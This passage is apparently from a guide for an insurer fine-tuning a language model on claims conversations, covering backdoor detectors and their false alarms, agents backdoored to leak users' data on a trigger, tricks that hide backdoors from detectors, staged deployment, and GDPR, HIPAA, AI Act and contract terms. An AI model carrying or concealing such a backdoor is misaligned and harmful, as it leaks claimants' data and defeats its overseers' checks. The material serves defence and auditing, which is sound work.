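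*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) detects a backdoor by trying to add another. The researchers start teaching the same new backdoor to the suspect model and to a clean one. If the suspect's error is clearly lower at the start, they conclude that it already has a backdoor, reasoning that this makes the new one easier to learn. The difference was similar whether the suspect had one backdoor or nine. However, they drew the new backdoor from the same collection as the planted ones, so the suspect had already trained on similar examples, which may explain part of the difference. They give no false alarm rate. The insurer would have to use an in-house reference as its clean model, because honest tuning could also change the starting error.

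### A monitor that flagged almost everything

*Watch the Weights*, a method by Zhong and Raghunathan, checks prompts while the model is in use. It subtracts the base model's weights from the tuned model's to find the main directions of change. It then records how strongly the model's internal numbers line up with those directions on a sample of normal prompts, and flags any later prompt that falls outside the recorded range. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that in its original tests it stopped up to 100% of prompts with triggers, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

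Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, got a very different result. They tuned AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software, to work in an online shop, in an airline's customer service and on websites. Their backdoors made an agent send a user's private information to an outside server when a trigger appeared. For the shop agent, 40 poisoned records had no effect, but 100 out of about 4,000 made the attack work 97% of the time. Poisoned agents completed their normal tasks about as often as clean ones, so a customer that measured only task success would not have noticed the backdoor.

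The monitor caught every attack on these agents, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless airline tasks and 100% of the harmless web tasks. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a trigger and the false alarm rate is 97%, an alarm raises the probability of a trigger from 0.1% to only 0.103%. With a false alarm rate of 1%, an alarm would raise that probability to about 9%.

Boisvert and colleagues blame the sample of normal prompts. For the airline agent, it consisted mostly of general examples of software use, so real airline conversations looked abnormal. The insurer is better placed because it would have 18,000 other conversations from the same claims department to set the normal range if it tuned on 2,000. It should leave out any from people it suspects, since the monitor would treat a trigger in the sample as normal. It should then measure false alarms on recent conversations that it didn't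 use to set the range. At 500 conversations a day, staff would have to read five false alarms if the rate were 1% and 485 if it were 97%.

Petrowitsch and colleagues instead translate the directions of the weight change into words, which requires no prompts. With a LoRA adapter, the weight change is the product BA, so an adapter with r = 8 has at most eight directions per matrix. Their best version put a word related to the backdoor among its first ten words in 11 of 12 tests on a model with 4 billion weights. They knew which word to look for, but the insurer would have to read the lists and decide what was suspicious.

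They also found two ways to hide a backdoor from this method. An attacker can reorder the model's hidden units, which changes the weights but not the behaviour, or train only the matrices that read from the model's main stream of numbers, not those that write to it. Diff Mining still worked against both tricks, but no single method withstood both these tricks and the penalty that defeated Diff Mining. A thorough reordering changes the weights in far more than eight directions, so the insurer can rule it out by accepting only a small adapter.

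A variant that searches for triggers ranked them first or second in some models. It ranked the same phrases just as high in control models trained on them with normal answers, so a high rank shows only that the model learned to recognise a phrase. The insurer can check any candidate phrase with another paired test, by adding it to 100 claims and counting how many decisions change.

| Detector | Access needed | Backdoors found | False alarms | What made the test easier |
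|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-to-input loops | Answers | 5 of 6 models | 1 of 6 clean models | 80% of the training data was poisoned |
| Mystery shopping | Raw output scores, the data and the settings | All 14 models, at best | None of 14 | Image classifiers, and a provider that made no attempt to evade the test |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 36 of 41 models | None of 13 | Triggers with a fixed response |
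| *BackFlush* | Weights, and a clean model | No rate given | Not reported | The new backdoor resembled the old ones |
| *Watch the Weights*, original tests | Weights of both models, and normal prompts | Up to 100% of prompts with triggers | Under 1% | A suitable sample of normal prompts |
| *Watch the Weights*, in *Malice in Agentland* | The same | 100% | 97–100% of harmless tasks | Nothing obvious |

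### Teams that searched for planted faults

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran TrojAI, a long exercise in detecting hidden backdoors in models, starting in 2020. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, and the organisers tested them on models the teams hadn't seen. The detectors could examine the whole model but didn't need control of its training.

The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main approaches. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights was fast and worked best on small models when the teams had reference models to compare, but it was much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model to an input that causes the bad behaviour, was arguably the most successful approach but needed far more computation. Reese and colleagues consider traditional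 detection infeasible for large language models because they have so many possible inputs. Microsoft's scanner, published within weeks of the report, suggests this is too pessimistic for simple triggers.

TrojAI also found backdoors that nobody had planted. If most of the cows in a model's training images stand on grass, the model may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger. A detector's alarm therefore doesn't prove sabotage, though the insurer would want to fix the fault either way.

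In a smaller exercise in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. One exercise is weak evidence, but a customer with only a model ID should expect an outside audit to find less than it would with the weights and training data.

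If the insurer hires auditors, it should give them the adapter, the base model and the signed dataset. It can also plant a harmless backdoor in a second adapter and ask them to examine both without saying which is which. If they miss the planted backdoor, their failure to find one in the first adapter is weak evidence that it has none.

### Whether further tuning removes a backdoor

Another round of tuning on clean data may not remove an attack hidden in the model. Boisvert and colleagues tried this on the airline agent with up to about 5,000 clean records, and the attack still worked more than 90% of the time. For the web agent, they used the original data with every poisoned record removed, and the attack still worked every time.

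Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, didn't help either. After three rounds on 200 shop tasks, the agent's task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack's success rate hardly changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, and an agent can do that while leaking data. Earlier research that Haselhorst and colleagues cite found that training a model against its own bad behaviour can even teach it to hide its trigger better.

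There is also evidence that tuning can remove a backdoor, such as Souly and colleagues' corrective examples, though those targeted a known behaviour. The backdoors that survived clean tuning in *Malice in Agentland* came from training data that was 25% or 50% poisoned, so a backdoor planted with 100 records among 20,000 (0.5%) might be easier to remove.

*BackFlush* doesn't require knowledge of the trigger. It first tunes the model on its normal task and on unrelated science questions. It then continues the normal training while making the model unlearn the science questions, by pushing its internal representation of them in the opposite direction. Unlearning the questions also removes the old backdoors. On three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, this cut the attacks' success rate from 93–99% to under 1%, while seven other methods left it between 13% and 60%. The models became slightly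 worse at predicting ordinary stories.

Rachapudi and colleagues could measure this because they had planted the triggers themselves. The insurer doesn't know the trigger, so it couldn't tell whether the treatment had worked. Reese and colleagues similarly conclude for TrojAI as a whole that treatment can reduce the threat but can't assure defenders that a model is clean.

An insurer that suspects its adapter should therefore throw it away, check the data again and train a new one on the original base model. When training takes only a few minutes, this is easier than repairing the adapter. If the base model is suspect, the insurer should use a different one, since *Malice in Agentland* suggests that tuning on clean data may not remove a backdoor.

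### Releasing the model in stages

Since some backdoors may be undetectable even in principle, the insurer should limit what the model can do after it passes the tests. Microsoft also recommends monitoring models in use and treating its scanner as only one of several defences. Once it has also tested the model for memorised conversations, the insurer could release it like this:

1. For two weeks, the model drafts replies that nobody sends. Staff answer the claims as usual, and software lists every case in which the model's decision differs from theirs.
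2. The model drafts replies to 5% of new claims, chosen at random. A claims handler reads and sends each one.
3. The insurer extends this to all routine claims. Staff still read every refusal, every payment above a fixed amount and a random sample of the rest.
4. If the results stay good for several months, the insurer can raise the amount, but the model never gets the authority to make large payments.

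The first two stages should reveal ordinary mistakes and large biases. They probably won't reveal a backdoor, because an attacker can wait until testing ends to use the trigger. The limit on payments works even if nobody finds the trigger. With a €500 limit, an attacker would have to submit 100 claims to steal €50,000, and 100 claims with the same odd phrase are much easier to notice than one.

Software that screens conversations for harmful content is a poor substitute for these limits. Boisvert and colleagues tested two such programs on agents that had been poisoned through the websites and tools that supplied their training data. The attack still succeeded in 85% to 100% of tasks.

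For every reply, the insurer should log the claim number, the model's draft, any changes by staff, the hashes of the adapter and base model, and the settings. The claims system already holds the conversation, so the log doesn't need another copy. With a closed service, the insurer has no weights to hash, so it can instead send the same 200 test claims every day with random sampling switched off. If the decisions suddenly change, it can investigate whether the provider has replaced the model.

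The insurer should also keep either the previous adapter and its settings or enough trained staff to answer claims without a model, and practise switching back before it has to. The provider of a closed service may already have withdrawn the previous model. Switching back doesn't correct decisions the faulty model has already made, so the insurer should use the log to find and review the affected claims.

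The log can also help the insurer find a trigger after the first fraud. Suppose the insurer discovers five claims that the model should have refused. Software can look for phrases that appear in most of them but hardly anywhere else, then remove each phrase in turn and run the claims through the model again. If the model refuses the claims once "as the heron flies" is gone, the insurer has found the trigger and can search all other claims for it.

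## What the contract and the law require

If a thief copies the conversations, or the tuned model wrongly refuses claims, the claimants will probably turn to the insurer first. Data protection law and the contract determine how much of the cost the insurer can pass on to the provider.

### Controller and processor

Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf. The insurer is the controller, because it decided to tune a model on its claims conversations. The tuning provider and the labelling firm are processors as long as they follow the insurer's instructions. If the provider uses the conversations for its own purposes, such as improving its own models, it becomes a controller for that use and needs a separate legal justification.

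The insurer also needs a justification for using the data, which no contract with the provider can supply. Claimants described their operations to get their claims paid, not to train a model, and the GDPR has stricter rules for health data.

Article 28 allows the insurer to hire only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of proper data protection, and it requires a written contract. The Data Protection Commission's *A Practical Guide to Controller-Processor Contracts*, from the Irish regulator, explains that the contract must describe the work, its purpose and duration, the types of data and the groups of people concerned. The contract must also oblige the provider to:

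- use the data only on the insurer's documented instructions
- bind its staff to confidentiality
- keep the data secure
- hire subcontractors only with the insurer's written permission, and on equivalent terms
- help the insurer respond to claimants who ask to see, correct or delete their data
- help with breach notices and risk assessments
- delete or return the data at the end, as the insurer chooses
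- supply evidence of compliance and allow audits

The insurer can use the European Commission's model clauses, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, instead of drafting all these terms itself. If the insurer gives general permission for subcontractors, the provider must announce each change so that the insurer can object. The provider remains liable to the insurer for a subcontractor's failures.

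Under Article 82, a claimant can demand full compensation from either company if both are responsible for the harm, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. A provider that followed its instructions and met its own legal duties owes no compensation.

Most EU insurers have also had to comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act since January 2025. Their contracts for computing services must state where the provider stores and processes data, and ensure that the insurer can get its data back if the provider fails. If the service supports a critical or important function, which claims handling may well be, the insurer must also have the right to inspect and audit the provider.

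### Security, breaches and transfers abroad

Article 32 of the GDPR requires both companies to provide security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the cost and the available technology. It lists encryption, pseudonymisation and regular testing as examples but doesn't prescribe a method. For companies that tune models, the law firm MoFo recommends encrypting the dataset, keeping it separate from other data and controlling access to it. An insurer that did all this but sent 20,000 conversations when 2,000 would have been enough could still break the GDPR's separate rule against using more personal data than necessary.

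Under Article 33, a provider that discovers a personal data breach must tell the insurer "without undue delay". The insurer then has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the stolen file contained diagnoses, the insurer would probably have to tell the claimants as well. In the EDPB's view, the 72 hours start when the provider informs the insurer, so a slow provider doesn't make the insurer miss its deadline, but it does leave the claimants without a warning for longer.

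The proposed Digital Omnibus would extend the deadline for reporting a data breach to 96 hours and require reports only for high-risk breaches, but EU lawmakers have not agreed on it, so the 72-hour rule still applies.

The insurer may send personal data outside the European Economic Area only if the Commission has decided that the destination protects it adequately, or if another safeguard is in place. The usual safeguard is a set of standard contractual clauses, together with a check that local law won't undermine them. The Court of Justice struck down special arrangements for US companies in 2015 and again in 2020, so an insurer that uses a US provider should have these clauses ready even if a current arrangement covers the provider. The same rules apply when a subcontractor in India remotely reads a file stored in Ireland, because remote access counts as a transfer.

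### The HIPAA business associate agreement

If a US health insurer wanted a model like the one in the running example, its tuning provider would be a business associate under HIPAA, and the insurer would need a signed business associate agreement before sending identifiable records. HIPAA generally doesn't cover insurers that only replace lost income, like the one in the example.

The agreement must set out what the provider may do with the records. It must also require safeguards, reports of unauthorised use, and the same restrictions on subcontractors. When the agreement ends, the provider must return or destroy the records if that is feasible. HIPAA requires the provider to report a breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it, so a health insurer could learn in December of a theft the provider discovered in October.

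Some services offer an agreement that doesn't cover tuning. OpenAI's healthcare addendum lets customers process health records with eligible features under particular retention settings. Uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs aren't eligible for those settings, so a health insurer apparently can't use either for records covered by HIPAA.

Signing an agreement can also change what a company does with the data. The speech-recognition company AssemblyAI trains its models on some customers' redacted files, but not on files from customers with a business associate agreement, according to its page *Are files submitted to the API used for model training?* (2026).

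### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act counts an organisation as a "provider" if it develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The insurer can therefore be a provider under the Act even if another company did all the training.

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not drafting replies to claimants. The insurer's model is therefore probably not high-risk as planned, but it would become so if the insurer later used it to set health insurance premiums. Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a company takes on a provider's duties under the Act if it substantially modifies someone else's system or repurposes it for a high-risk use.

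Two of those duties bear directly on tuning. Article 10, on data governance, requires the AI Act provider to document where the training data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it, and to look for biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoned data and tampered models where appropriate. An insurer that kept a signed dataset and a record of its tests would already have much of the evidence. Article 25 also requires the AI Act provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, which would give the insurer a legal basis for requesting training logs and checkpoints.

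None of these duties applies yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties themselves are unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the amendment as mostly cosmetic, delaying the deadlines without fixing the law. The delay still helps a customer choosing a provider now, but a model it tunes in 2026 may well be in use in December 2027, when it will be too late to record where each conversation came from.

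The Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2026. If the model starts answering claimants directly, they must know they are dealing with an AI system.

### When tuning makes the customer a model provider

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models that customers tune. Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

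The insurer is nowhere near this threshold. A common estimate of training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), is

6 × weights × tokens processed

For an original model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, this gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Three passes over the insurer's million tokens take about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the insurer could repeat the job more than 1.6 million times before reaching the threshold.

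The law firm Freshfields explains that a customer that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable ones). Even the lower figure is enough compute for about 230,000 of the insurer's jobs.

A customer that did cross the threshold would have to document only its own changes and new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later tuning counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

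This calculation does not affect whether the insurer is running a high-risk system, because even a two-minute tuning job could produce a model that sets health insurance premiums.

### What five services promise

Thinking Machines Lab, which runs the tuning service Tinker, publishes unusually detailed terms. The table compares its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) with the published terms and documentation of four larger services, including AWS's *Encryption of custom models*.

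| Service | Uploaded files and checkpoints | Use for the provider's own models | Subcontractors | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeps files and job data until the customer deletes them, and the last three checkpoints | None unless the customer opts in | Uses several, including Cloudflare | By the customer, or on a date the customer sets for a file |
| AWS Bedrock | Keeps no training data after the job, but stores the tuned model | None | Promises not to distribute training data to third parties | The customer can delete the model |
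| Microsoft Foundry | Keeps files and tuned models in the customer's Azure account | None without permission | Gives OpenAI and other model makers no access | By the customer, at any time |
| Together AI | Stores a token archive and intermediate versions that customers can download | None unless the customer opts in | The customer should ask for a list | The customer should ask for a date for each stored copy |
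| Thinking Machines Lab | Keeps files as long as it needs them for the service | No training, but may use anonymised personal data for its own purposes | Names Google Cloud, Cloudflare, WorkOS and OpenAI | At the customer's written request |

AWS makes the strongest promise about the dataset. Oracle's *Data Handling in Generative AI* similarly promises that the training data stays in the customer's own storage and that Oracle keeps none of it after the job. By contrast, a provider that keeps data "until deleted" will keep it indefinitely if the customer forgets to delete it.

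The insurer can't send its conversations to two of the five services under their standard terms. Thinking Machines Lab bars health and financial information, and Together AI bars financial or medical information "of any nature". Removing the claimants' names might not solve this, because a knee operation is still medical information. To use either service, the insurer would have to negotiate a separate agreement. If it uploaded the file to Thinking Machines Lab anyway, it would break the terms and have to cover that company's losses from any resulting lawsuit.

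Together AI's standard terms also create no duty of confidentiality unless the parties agree to one in writing. An insurer that only clicked "accept" would have much less protection than it probably assumed.

Thinking Machines Lab promises not to use customers' content to improve its technology. But its data processing agreement, which takes priority on data protection matters, lets it anonymise personal data and use the result for its own purposes. Even if the company never intends to use claims conversations this way, the insurer should have the permission removed, because people can often be identified from a conversation after their names are taken out.

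A customer might choose Thinking Machines Lab to avoid sending anything to OpenAI, and then find OpenAI on the lab's subcontractor list as a supplier of content moderation. The lab gives 14 days' notice of new subcontractors, which is short for an insurer whose legal department has to approve each one.

### Clauses worth adding

The GDPR's mandatory terms protect personal data but were not written for tuned models, so the insurer should try to add several others.

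The contract should limit the provider to a named purpose. "Providing the services" is too vague. The contract should allow the provider to train one adapter for the insurer on the file with a stated hash, and should forbid any other use of the data, even after anonymisation. The customer-service company Intercom, for example, trains its own models on anonymised conversations between its AI agent and its customers' users unless the customer opts out.

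The provider's staff should need the insurer's approval in advance each time they want access to the training file, and each request should give a name, a reason and a time limit. In an emergency, the provider could act first and report within a day. Microsoft has fairly strict rules for employees who review suspicious prompts, requiring secure workstations and temporary permission for access, but the employees' own managers grant that permission.

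The contract should set the deadline for breach notice in hours, and 24 is a reasonable choice. The deadline should run from when the vendor first suspects that a credential has been misused, not from when it can prove that data was taken. The intruder at Fireworks took Uber's data after Fireworks had discovered the misused credentials but before it warned Uber.

Audit rights need to work after an incident. Thinking Machines Lab allows one audit a year, with 30 days' notice and an agreed scope. This suits a routine inspection, but after a theft the insurer would need to see the access logs within days. The contract should also allow audits of the training itself, including checkpoints and the records used at each step, because the GDPR's audit right concerns data protection and may not cover whether the provider trained the model honestly.

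The contract should give the insurer ownership of the adapter, every checkpoint and the saved optimiser state, and forbid the provider from using any of them or training another model on their output. It should also require the provider to delete them, as a duty separate from deleting the dataset, because the duty to delete personal data might not cover the weights. A model trained on personal data can sometimes count as anonymous. Ownership is worth less if the customer can't download the model. OpenAI will shut down tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, regardless of who owns the changes.

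Nobody can prove that no copy of the data remains. A useful deletion certificate lists each copy (the upload, the token archive, the checkpoints, the tuned model and anything a subcontractor held), with the date it was deleted and the date the backups will expire. Thinking Machines Lab will certify that it has destroyed confidential material, but exempts ordinary network backups.

Destroying a customer-managed key is better evidence of deletion for any copy encrypted under it. However, revoking a key may not stop a model already in use. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest*, deployed tuned models keep running until the customer deletes the deployments.

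Promises to delete data usually make an exception for data that the law requires the provider to keep, and OpenAI's promise does too. In 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep conversations that it would normally have deleted. The insurer should require the provider to report any such order that it can legally disclose.

Finally, the provider should warrant that it used the agreed base model, settings and dataset, and added no records. But under its standard terms, Thinking Machines Lab accepts no responsibility for the creation of tuned models and, like Together AI, supplies its service "as is". A warranty makes the provider answerable for what a dishonest employee does, though it won't stop that employee. The insurer will also need the logs and checkpoints to prove a breach of the warranty.

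These clauses give little protection if the provider's liability is capped at a small sum. Thinking Machines Lab generally limits its liability to the previous 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, with exceptions that include gross negligence and breaches of the law. A job as small as the insurer's might cost only a few dollars, so the limit could well be $100. A limit based on the possible harm would be more sensible, and at €500 for each of 2,000 claimants it would be €1 million.

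A large service may refuse to negotiate over such a small job, while a contractor that wants the work may agree to most of this. An insurer that can't get the important clauses should either choose a service that keeps no training data or train the adapter in-house.

### "The provider is certified, so the dataset is protected"

Providers often advertise SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001. Both involve an outside examination, so they are better evidence than a provider's own assurances, but the examination does not cover the insurer's dataset.

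SOC 2 is a report by an independent accountant on a company's controls, such as how it grants and removes access. Every report covers security, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, which makes it much more useful.

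The insurer should read the audit report, not just check that the provider is certified. The report may not cover the tuning service, and it often leaves out the cloud company that hosts the training machines. It also lists controls that customers must operate themselves, such as cancelling old access keys. Auditors test samples, so they can miss rare failures. If a provider was late to remove access for 1% of departing staff, an auditor who checked 25 cases would find no late removals 78% of the time (0.99²⁵).

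ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI. A certification body checks whether the provider has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. A certified provider should have a process for judging the quality and origin of training data, but the certificate doesn't show that a particular model is free of backdoors or that an employee can't open the insurer's file.

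Neither one establishes compliance with the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's briefing, only harmonised standards published in the EU's Official Journal create a legal presumption of compliance. One European standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

"Zero data retention" is a more specific promise, but it mostly covers data other than the training set. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company won't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs aren't eligible. If an insurer switched this setting on, OpenAI wouldn't keep what new claimants write, but the 2,000 conversations the insurer had uploaded for training would stay on OpenAI's systems until someone deleted them.

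Zero data retention has limits even for prompts. OpenAI may hold encrypted intermediate calculations on its machines for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests, and it can withdraw the setting for particular models and customers after warning them in writing. At Together AI, the setting covers only later requests, so customers must delete older data separately. Together AI states on one help page that new customers start with zero data retention, but on another that prompt storage is on by default. The insurer should check the setting in its own account before sending the first message.
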